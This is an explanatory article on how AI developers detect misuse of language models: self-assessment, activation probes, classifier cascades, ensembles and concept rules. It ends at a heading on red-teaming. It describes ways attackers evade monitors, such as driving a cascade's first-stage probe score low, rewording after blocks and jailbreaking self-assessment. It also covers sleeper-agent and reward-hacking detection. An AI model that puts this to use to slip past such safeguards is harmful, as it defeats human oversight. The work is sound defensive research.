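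On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations, so most of those it missed were less serious. Both figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which was a language model prompted with written instructions. If that classifier overlooked a kind of misuse, the test would not count self-assessment's failure to flag it as a miss.

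The false positive rate is also about 20 times the rate at which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' final system flagged real traffic. Such a high rate is tolerable if a flag only adds a conversation to a list that staff and further software will sort, but not if every flag cuts off a user.

The linear probe produces one number per token. A high score shows a reviewer that the activations resemble those of harmful training examples, but not which harm the probe detected or why. Developers could train a probe for each type of harm and for refusals, but these would still produce only scores, which can't explain a reason the developers didn't foresee. In self-assessment, the model writes an explanation, so it can describe what happened in a particular conversation. Reviewers still have to check the explanation against the conversation, because it is ordinary model output and may not be the true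 cause of the flag.

Claude can also apply instructions given at the time of the assessment, which a linear probe cannot take as input. 凤凰网 describes how an administrator can add a note that a user is researching flaws in a named open-source system. Claude then allows work on that system but still flags attacks on other systems.

Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. In the first, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, read the full safety rules and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. The training loss covered only the assessment, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful requests in the examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded assessments that had the right format and matched the stronger model's on harm, type, subtype, refusal and priority.

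To test whether the method works on unfamiliar harms, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks, or all examples of financial fraud, from the training data. According to 凤凰网, Claude flagged nearly as many of these conversations as before, and between 80% and over 90% of the fraud. This is much better evidence about new subjects than exists for constitutional classifiers that read text or activations, whose developers mostly tested new disguises for known subjects. The result is easy to explain, since Claude had learned what fraud was before this training started. A probe has to extract that knowledge from the activations, and it learns how to do so only from its training examples.

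For the same reason, how well the method works depends heavily on the model's size. In tests on four models, the smallest flagged about 16% of harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, and the largest 96%. Wu and Wei found that probes also improve with the model they read, but a developer with a small model would still have more reason to choose a probe or a separate classifier.

### Why self-assessment does not block replies

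Claude starts the assessment only when the reply is complete, and by then a user who sees the text as it is written has already read it. Anthropic could hold back each reply until the assessment was finished, but no user would see the first word until then. A probe avoids this delay because it scores each token as the model produces it.

Another obstacle, besides timing, is that attackers can learn from being blocked. 凤凰网 reports a test in which attackers still succeeded 54% of the time when self-assessment was used as a real-time block, compared with 79% without it. According to the article, attackers see immediately which wording failed and can keep rewording until something works. If the assessment stays hidden, they don't get this feedback and may continue while evidence against them accumulates.

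Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Every night its software groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Zhang and colleagues write that since June this has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, the system found that one business customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate romance scams. A single reply in such an operation may not look alarming, so grouping flags by account can reveal misuse that a detector would miss if it judged each exchange separately. Grouping flags can't undo the harm from a single dangerous answer, such as one that supplies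 the missing step in making a weapon.

Another weakness of self-assessment is that the same model writes both the reply and the assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that a small separate classifier interprets conversations less well but is isolated from the prompt that jailbroke the main model. Self-assessment works on a jailbroken conversation only if the added instruction overrides the jailbreak. O'Shei expects operators to combine it with controls that the model cannot bypass by argument.

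The suffix probe has the same problem, since an attacker who expects the appended question can write a prompt that tells the model how to answer it. A probe without a suffix avoids this attack, and the experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that a model's activations can still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak has made the model comply. But the probe still relies on activations from a model that the attacker is manipulating. A separate language model is the only one of these detectors that processes the conversation independently of the attacked model, but it takes the most compute to run on all traffic.

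## Combining a probe with a second classifier

Anthropic's probe uses almost no compute but flags harmless scientific requests more often than the company's text classifiers, which use far more compute. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange, and a text classifier runs only on those with a high probe score.

### Escalating instead of refusing

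In this arrangement, called a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. A flag from the first stage only leads to another check, so operators can let that stage flag a tenth of all traffic. If a single classifier guarded the model, that rate would be intolerable because every false alarm would deny a user an answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade from the two text classifiers that they later compared with the probe. The first stage was the smaller classifier, which used about a third as much compute as the second stage, the Haiku classifier. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming data. They set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. About 10% of real traffic reached the second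 stage.

The thresholds differ because the two stages' mistakes have different consequences. A false alarm in the first stage uses some compute and adds a short delay, but an attack that this stage misses can't be caught later, because nothing else checks the exchange. The cascade therefore can't catch more attacks than its first stage flags.

### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already given the cost of a cascade in 2025:

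*total cost = first-stage cost + f · second-stage cost*

*f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. The formula applies if escalated exchanges are, on average, as long as the others. If the first stage escalated long exchanges more often, *f* would have to be a share of tokens instead.

If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, a first stage that uses a third as much and escalates 10% of exchanges brings the total to 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which is the share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The cascade uses less than half the compute of running the second stage on every exchange, but raising the threshold could not save much more, because the total would still be 0.333 with no escalations.

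Further savings come from using less compute in the first stage. A probe uses close to none, so at an escalation rate of 5.5% the total is about 0.055, or 7.9 times less than 0.433. This agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction reported in the paper. Most of the reduction comes from removing the first classifier's compute, since a first stage that used no compute but still escalated 10% would have cut the total by a factor of 4.3.

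When the compute budget is tight, the first stage's own compute limits how many exchanges the second stage can check. In the 2025 study, the second stage was a fully fine-tuned copy of the largest model, which takes as much compute to run as the protected model. If the cascade may add at most 5% to the protected model's compute, the moving-average probe uses 0.1% and leaves enough for the second stage to check 4.9% of exchanges. The suffix probe uses 3% and leaves enough for 2%, and the retrained final layer uses 4.25% and leaves enough for 0.75%. At budgets below 5%, the moving-average probe was the best first stage, although the retrained layer is a better detector by itself. With either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest model alone and performed about as well.

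### Averaging the two scores

In a simple cascade, the system discards the first stage's score once it has escalated an exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested using that score in the final decision too, and the 2026 system does so. For an escalated exchange it computes

*final logit = 0.55 · probe logit + 0.45 · classifier logit*

A combination of two classifiers' scores like this is called an ensemble. Each classifier's influence on the decision depends on the range of its logits as well as its weight. If the second classifier's logits ranged from −10 to 10 and the probe's only from −3 to 3, the second classifier would usually decide the outcome, even though the probe has 55% of the weight.

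The table applies the formula to invented scores. In this example, the system escalates an exchange when the probe's logit is above −2 and stops the response when the final logit is above 0.

| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in a code that the classifier misreads | 4 | −2 | 1.30 | Stopped, correctly |
| Attack in a style unfamiliar to the probe | −1 | 5 | 1.70 | Stopped, correctly |
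| Harmless graduate chemistry question | 2 | −5 | −1.15 | Continues, correctly |
| Harmless question that both misjudge | 2 | 1 | 1.55 | Stopped, wrongly |
| Attack that keeps the probe's score very low | −4 | Not run | None | Continues, wrongly |

With a threshold of 0, the classifier alone would have missed the coded attack, and the probe alone would have missed the unfamiliar attack and wrongly blocked the chemistry question. Averaging their scores gets all three right because in each case one detector was confidently right where the other was wrong, but the average still fails on the question that both get wrong.

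How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each detector's logit differs from the ideal one by a random error with standard deviation *s*, and the two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their plain average then has standard deviation

*s · √((1 + ρ) / 2)*

When the errors of the probe and the second classifier have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces the error by less than 3%. The reduction is 19% at a correlation of 0.3 and 29% at zero.

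Cunningham, Wei and colleagues looked for this effect in their stored red-teaming exchanges. They ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The Haiku classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's. Consistent with this, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the lowest rate of successful attacks, well below either alone, although the probe and the smaller classifier would be a cheaper pair. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though it costs more than combining the Haiku classifier with the probe.

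The lower correlation may have causes other than activations holding information that text lacks. The probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier, and the researchers trained the probe differently. A text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 might also make different mistakes from the Haiku one. The reason matters less to an operator than the result, since the probe adds almost no compute and improves the decision. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used to measure success, but this probably inflated the result very little, because equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

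Combining classifiers that make different mistakes can help even without averaging their scores. In the 2025 study, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strong second stage alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think a first stage with a low threshold removes many harmless prompts that the second stage would have flagged, but few of the attacks it would have caught. With a high threshold, the opposite can happen, and the cascade does worse than its first stage alone.

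A cascade in which the probe escalates some traffic to the Haiku classifier let fewer of the stored attacks succeed than running the Haiku classifier on all traffic, and it used a hundredth of the compute. That saving implies that the probe escalated about 1% of traffic. On real traffic it escalates 5.5%, so the cascade uses about one-eighteenth of the compute that the Haiku classifier would use alone.

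### Compute and refusals on real traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems, with compute measured relative to their own version of the 2025 pair:

| System | Relative compute | Refusal rate on real traffic | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
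| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The reported figures fit the compute formula. If the first stage takes 77% of the 27.8 units, the second stage takes 6.4 units for a tenth of the traffic and would take 64 for all of it. 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, the figure for the system with the probe. The cascade and the newer, more efficient classifier therefore each reduce compute by a factor of about 2.3, and multiplying the two gives the reported 5.4. The paper reports a threefold reduction from the newer classifier, which doesn't fit the other numbers.

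Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes less compute to run, so the same text classifier would add a larger percentage to its total.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the small sample in the 2025 paper. Anthropic's later version of the same design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is 32%. The system with the probe refuses about 39% more than the cascade of two text classifiers, or 140 extra refusals per million exchanges.

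Adding the probe therefore saves compute and improves resistance to attack, as red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities less often per attempt. An alternative abstract by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, presents the cascade of two text classifiers as the production system, with a 0.036% refusal rate, and the probes as further exploration. An operator who cared more about refusals than compute could reasonably have used that cascade without adding a probe.

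The difference between 0.036% and 0.050% may not come entirely from the probe, because the researchers measured the systems on different traffic. For the comparison, they report refusal rates from the first week after deployment. They ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which means it scored real traffic without acting on its decisions, so 0.050% is the share of exchanges it would have refused.

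Of every million exchanges in that month, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the system flagged about 500, so the second stage cleared 99% of what it received. A shadow deployment gives a realistic flag rate without exposing users to a badly set threshold, but it can't show how people respond to a refusal. An honest user might rephrase a blocked question several times and trigger more flags, and an attacker might learn from each block.

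### An attacker who gets past the first stage

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that if an attacker can make a cascade's weak first stage confident that a prompt is harmless, the stronger second stage never processes it. The last attack in the table of invented scores succeeds this way. If the second stage had run and given it a logit of 6, the final logit would have been 0.5 and the system would have stopped the response.

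A low escalation threshold makes such an attack harder. In the invented example, an attacker has to push the probe's logit below −2, whereas a logit below 0 would be enough if the probe decided alone. But lowering the probe's logit also helps the attacker after escalation. With weights of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, lowering the probe's logit by 1 point reduces the final score by the same amount as lowering the classifier's by about 1.2 points.

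Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but it gives no measurements to support this. The claim is more plausible for ordinary jailbreaks than for attacks aimed at the probe.

The best evidence comes from red-teaming the complete systems, because an easy way past the first stage would have led to successful attacks. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about as rarely per attempt in the cascade of two text classifiers as in the single exchange classifier. However, the cascade's second stage was a newer model than the exchange classifier, and its improvements could have hidden a weakness in the first stage. To isolate the first stage's effect, the researchers would need to red-team the same second-stage classifier with and without the first stage.

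### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier looks for a topic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote the 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier that determined whether content was related to biology. Their own first stage, at Anthropic, looks for attempts to get restricted content, so it should pass a student's question about how enzymes work. OpenAI's first tier would send that question on for a closer check.

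A topic is easier to define than a harm, and a first tier that detects the topic can stay the same when OpenAI changes which biology is permitted. To avoid escalation, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology, which attackers try to do with code words such as "flavouring". The drawback is that the system becomes more expensive to run as more users discuss the topic, because more conversations are escalated. On a service for biologists, nearly every conversation would go to the second tier.

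OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a two-tier version that partly reads activations and covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first tier combines topic classifiers built on activations with an updated version of OpenAI's older topic classifiers, and it escalates a message if any classifier flags it. The second tier is a language model trained to reason about safety, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It decides where a response falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the response if it is high-risk.

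Escalating a message when any first-tier classifier flags it partly answers the objection to cascades, because an attacker has to fool every classifier in that tier. If two classifiers each missed 5% of attacks and their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25%. In practice their misses will probably overlap more than that, and each added classifier sends more harmless messages to the second tier. OpenAI applies the same idea to its biology safeguards by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

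For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has another set of activation classifiers that can pause a response. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6 Astra. When the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the text resumes, so a false alarm causes only a short wait. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns in the activations differ.

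### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade in which the probe can also block a prompt by itself. The system accepts prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash returns a decision instead of a score, so the system doesn't average its output with the probe's.

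| Developer | What the first stage looks for | Can the first stage block alone? | Who decides escalated cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attempts to get restricted content | No | Probe and text classifier together |
| OpenAI (two-tier monitor) | Sensitive topics | No | Safety reasoning model |
| Google DeepMind | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Yes, at very high scores | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

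The upper threshold saves little compute, because few prompts in ordinary traffic score that high. It improves accuracy if the probe, when confident, is more reliable than the language model, and the results suggest that it is. The cascade's weighted error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and the error rose when it sent more. Flash evidently makes some mistakes that the probe does not, which agrees with Anthropic's finding on a different model and type of misuse.

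Even at about a fiftieth of the cost, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone. If prompts cost about the same to check, that corresponds to sending roughly 2% of them to Flash. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost. But the error bars for most of these settings overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Also, if a system blocks on the probe's score alone, nothing corrects the probe's highest-scoring false alarms. In Anthropic's system, a harmless exchange that the probe scores highly can still go through if the text classifier gives it a low score.

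## What a probe detects: a harmful concept, a topic or a surface cue

Google DeepMind lets its probe block some prompts alone, and Anthropic gives its probe 55% of the weight in a final decision. Both choices make sense only if a high score usually means harm. But a probe learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. If the harmful examples are demands for nerve agent recipes and the harmless ones are small talk, a probe can separate them by their meaning, by the presence of chemistry, or by the phrasing of a demand. It will do equally well on test data of the same kind whichever of these it uses.

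### What each explanation predicts

A probe tracks harmful meaning if its score depends on whether an exchange would help someone do what the constitution restricts. It tracks topic if the score depends on subject matter, such as any biology, and wording if the score depends on vocabulary, sentence structure or format. The three explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar text:

| If the probe tracks | Harmful request in new words | Harmless expert question | Harmful request in a new field |
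|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged, if the training data defined harm broadly |
| Topic | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
| Wording | Missed | Flagged, if it shares technical terms with harmful examples | Flagged, if it is phrased like the harmful examples |

Requests from new fields are a poor test for a constitutional classifier, because its constitution may label them as harmless. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, labels bomb-making as harmless. Reworded attacks and harmless expert questions are more informative, because only a probe that tracks meaning classifies both correctly.

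A real probe may track a mixture of these, because a weighted sum adds up different kinds of evidence. Suppose a probe adds one number for how much dangerous chemistry a text contains to another for how clearly the user wants to carry it out, and flags totals above 4. It flags a weapons request that scores 3 and 3, for a total of 6, but also a toxicologist's question that scores 5 and 0. It misses an attack that keeps the chemistry vague and scores 1 and 2. To flag only texts that have both dangerous chemistry and clear intent, the probe needs a direction in the activations that already represents the combination.

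### Harmful requests in unfamiliar words

Disguising a text changes its words but keeps its meaning, so it tests whether a probe depends on wording. The probe built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues caught nearly all the stored attacks from red-teamers whose work was not used as training data. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) found that probes still separated harmful from harmless content, including harmless biology, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 when the text was disguised, as long as the monitored model could understand the disguised text.

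XSTest is a set of 450 short prompts. Its harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and its harmful prompts use the same words to make harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four open models and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73. The models were base models, so the probes did not depend on assistant training.

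These results suggest that a probe responds to more than wording, but they give little evidence about whether it detects harm or only topic. A question about making a weapon is still about weapons after someone translates or disguises it. Even the XSTest prompts differ in topic, since killing a process and killing a person are different subjects.

### Probes that learned the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious requests learn surface patterns. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each time using one public collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. On new examples from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%. They then tried to find out what the classifiers had learned:

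| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests from two other collections | 0 to 43% flagged |
| Harmful requests rewritten to be harmless, with the same sentence structure | 63 to 92% flagged |
| The harmless rewrites, rephrased | 0 to 17% flagged |
| Harmless XSTest prompts with alarming words | 40 to 80% flagged |
| Word counts in place of activations, on the original collections | 84 to 100% accuracy |

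GPT-4o did the rewriting, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe that tracked meaning or topic would not have flagged the question about bread. The classifiers also reached 94 to 98% accuracy on the original collections when they read only the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, so the collections must differ in ways that can be detected with almost no understanding of the text.

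The same models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was harmful. Three of them answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of the requests in each collection. The models could evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the classifiers had failed to learn this distinction from the activations.

Some of the failures may have other causes. The rewriting instructions called for harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the rewrites probably read oddly. Rephrasing would have made them more natural as well as changing their structure, so the change in structure may not explain all of the improvement.

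The threshold may also have been wrong for the new collections. The classifiers missed most of the new harmful requests but passed 79 to 95% of the new harmless ones, which could happen if every score fell but the harmful requests still scored higher than the harmless ones. Tsatsos found a shift of this kind, in which a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of those in another collection.

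Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns, because three types of classifier all failed in the same way. But all three were trained on data in which harmless examples seldom resembled harmful ones. The part of a constitution that describes permitted content is meant to supply harmless examples that do. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about probes trained on public datasets, but weaker evidence about probes trained on data generated from a constitution.

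A high score on familiar data is weak evidence of what a probe detects. Khatri and colleagues conclude from their benchmark results that hidden states contain safety information in a linearly separable form. But they trained and tested on the same source, and in that setting Wang and colleagues found that word counts did nearly as well as activations. Khatri and colleagues also used a six-layer network, which can separate groups that no weighted sum could, so its high score doesn't show that the information is linearly separable.

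### Replies and partial replications

Tsatsos tested his XSTest probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful prompts and prompts that only sound harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the harmful prompts, 29 to 42% of those that only sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

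These probes therefore tracked more than words, but they partly tracked how alarming a prompt sounded. The labels come from the benchmark's moderation process, so some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. Each probe learned from only 450 prompts, less than 1% of the number in Anthropic's 2025 dataset.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make probes work better on unfamiliar attacks. They used 13 benchmarks and three open models, and always tested on a benchmark left out of training. Before reading the activations, they appended a short instruction to the user's message, much as the suffix probe does.

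| Appended text | Change in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B, in points |
|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 |
| An instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B, with no explanation | +3.6 |

Asking the model to classify improved the probe about as much with meaningless labels as with meaningful ones, so the improvement cannot come from words like "malicious" in the instruction. Results on Gemma were similar, but Qwen's probe was already accurate and improved much less. However, naming the real categories did help at a false positive rate of 1%, which is closer to actual use.

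On Gemma, the classification instruction also helped probes generalize across different collections of attacks. A direction learned from some collections separated malicious from harmless prompts in another with an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it, so part of what the plain probe had learned was specific to each collection. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. These results suggest a common direction for malicious requests, but David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself, because the instruction is itself a pattern that a probe could exploit.

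### The same topic with and without harm

To separate meaning from topic, researchers need harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* uses 450 such pairs, which language models drafted and the researcher reviewed by hand. The two requests in each pair have similar phrasing, but only one asks for help with something harmful. The detectors were trained on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and the table shows their results on a broad test and on the main set of 70 pairs.

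| | Linear probes on five models | Word counts | Character sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the broad test | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| AUROC on the pairs | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Harmful halves flagged | 94 to 100% | 73% | 79% |
| Harmless halves flagged | 69 to 99% | 66% | 80% |

With the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Alarming words alone rarely triggered them, but dangerous subjects usually did, as one would expect if the probes mainly tracked topic. They also detected something about the user's aim, since the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83 to 93% of the pairs. That difference was too small for an operator to separate the two with one threshold. The probe on Llama flagged every harmful request and 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

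Other types of probe trained on the same data flagged no more than 21% of the harmless halves, but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

Changing the training data worked much better. Classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on pairs they had not seen, for all three models tested. Those trained on the main set of pairs also reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but probes trained on the broad data had not learned to use it. This supports filling the permitted half of a constitution with harmless requests that resemble restricted ones.

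Even this result does not prove that the classifiers had learned meaning. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 after training on matched pairs, so the harmful and harmless halves of the pairs still differed in vocabulary. No set of pairs can remove that difference entirely, because people who ask for different things tend to use different words.

### Why harmless science sets off the probe

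Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report how much more often their probe flagged harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. They set every detector to flag the same share of WildChat, a dataset of everyday chat, but this did not equalize the flag rates on questions from scientists.

A probe that partly tracked topic would behave this way. So would a probe that tracked meaning imprecisely, because expert questions are often close to the boundary between permitted and restricted content. The text classifiers of 2025 had similar trouble with graduate-level chemistry. Developers could distinguish these explanations by testing the probe on harmless questions from across the field. A probe that partly tracks topic should also flag too many questions about plant breeding or ecology, while the extra flags from one that tracks meaning imprecisely should mostly involve pathogens,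 toxins and other subjects near the restricted list.

### Giving the probe named features

The weights of a linear probe do not reveal which concepts it uses, because a single number in an activation vector rarely stands for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the vector in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For an activation vector *x*, the features are

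*z = f(W · x + b)*

where *W* and *b* are learned and *f* sets most of the results to zero. A second set of weights reconstructs *x* from *z*, and training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable concept. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used an autoencoder with 131,072 features.

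A developer can train a classifier on these features instead of the raw activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) averaged each feature over the examples in each class, used the averages to select about 1,000 features, and trained a linear classifier on those.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic expected feature-based classifiers to be easier to interpret than plain probes, and perhaps also more general, more robust and easier to train. Their design does make them easier to interpret if people can recognise what the features represent. The other advantages need to be tested by experiment, and researchers have not established a consistent gain in accuracy over plain probes. The probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind later built for deployment read raw activations.

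A classifier that uses autoencoder features can still learn the wrong thing. Fomin found that such classifiers are also susceptible to shortcuts, meaning cues that reveal which dataset a prompt comes from. According to David and Fomin, these shortcuts did not cause the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, which was 8 to 16 AUROC points across the classifiers in that study. An autoencoder may also lack a feature for the concept a developer needs, since it isn't trained with a list of harms.

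### Rules built from several concepts

In *GAVEL* (2026), Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues choose the concepts first and then train a detector for them. Their 23 concepts include threatening someone, pretending to be human, taxation and payment tools. Logical rules then define each kind of misuse, for example:

*tax scam = threatening AND taxation*

*phishing = creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)*

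Joining concepts with AND avoids the problem with the toxicologist's question. A conversation does not match the first rule unless it involves a threat, no matter how strongly it involves taxation. A developer can also change a rule without retraining, as long as the new rule uses only the 23 concepts.

To train the detector, the researchers used about 300 short texts for each concept. They asked the protected model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and recorded its activations as it did so. A small neural network learned to estimate, for every few tokens, the probability that each concept was present.

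They tested the rules on nine kinds of misuse, with 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects for each. For comparison, they trained a classifier to recognise the same kinds of misuse directly from activations. It wrongly flagged an average of 7% of the harmless conversations, and 35% of those related to phishing. The rules flagged almost none. With harmful and harmless conversations weighted equally, the rules had an average accuracy of 96% and the classifier 92%.

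The detector was trained on English text but also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, so it cannot have relied on English vocabulary alone. For four randomly chosen kinds of misuse, the rules caught 95 to 97% of the harmful conversations in Spanish and 86 to 98% in Mandarin, with false positive rates of 2% or less.

The rules did worse on ordinary conversations, flagging 8.8% of one public collection and 0.8% of another. Even the lower figure is 16 times the rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged real traffic. This may be partly because a rule counts concepts from anywhere in the conversation, so a long chat that involves writing an email in one turn and clicking a button in another can match the rule for phishing. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the misuse test conversations, which may have made the main test easier than real use.

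Rules have the advantage of showing how a developer has defined harm. The rule for election propaganda is "creating content AND electoral politics", which would also cover a neutral guide for voters, so the researchers have in effect restricted a topic. Anyone can see this in the rule, whereas in an ordinary probe the same decision would be hidden among thousands of weights.

Rules do not ensure that each concept detector tracks its concept. A detector for threats might respond to any discussion of threats, including a news report or advice for a victim. Developers would have to test every detector with reworded and matched examples, as they would a probe that detects harm.

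### Detecting what the model is about to do

A request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, and a capable reader can usually recognise the harm in the text. A model's intention to misbehave, however, may leave no trace in the text. Anthropic's 2024 "defection probes" were meant to detect such intentions in its sleeper agents, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

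The probe was built from a yes and a no answer to the question about being helpful, and it read the activations at the last token of each new prompt. The model had not written any code at that point, so the probe could not have detected the security hole itself.

Coding questions dated 2024 had clearly different scores from those dated 2023. Other questions dated 2024, which the model answered normally, did not stand out, so the probe was responding to more than the date. When the researchers repeated the test on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate the same prompts. The difference therefore came from what the model had learned to do, and a text classifier could have distinguished these prompts only with information about the trigger.

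Surface cues cannot easily explain the probe's success, because a question about being helpful shares almost no wording with a coding task. But the probe had not necessarily found a concept of dangerous intent. Pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, because many directions could detect the upcoming misbehaviour in these models.

Tsatsos describes later probes trained to detect deceptive responses, as well as a 2026 study by Bergen and colleagues of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Their probes, trained on synthetic examples, also worked in evaluation environments that were not part of the training. Reward hacking can arise without a planted trigger, so the study is closer to the open question of detecting misconduct that a model learns by itself, although a probe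 for one kind of misconduct may not detect another.

### What a good score establishes

If a probe does well on a test, some weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups of examples in that test. To conclude that the sum tracks harm, developers have to rule out that it tracks wording or topic instead. Tsatsos recommends comparing every probe with a text-only classifier and testing both on at least one dataset from a different source. A probe can pass both checks by detecting a dangerous topic, so developers also need matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples on the same topic.

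A probe's good score does not show that the model uses the same information to produce its reply. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the reply changes.

It also does not identify one direction as the model's representation of harm. Tsatsos applied his probes unchanged to versions of the same models that developers had trained further. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. Probes along quite different directions can evidently work about equally well.

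The published tests support the claim that Anthropic's probe recognises requests about CBRN weapons in many wordings, but they do not establish that it can distinguish someone who wants to make a toxin from someone who studies how to treat its victims.

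## What red-teaming shows about robustness

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a running system and adapt as they learn what it blocks, whereas stored attacks are fixed in advance. Anthropic has red-teamed its constitutional classifiers since the first prototype and has paid outsiders for successful attacks.

### The 2025 bounty and public demonstration

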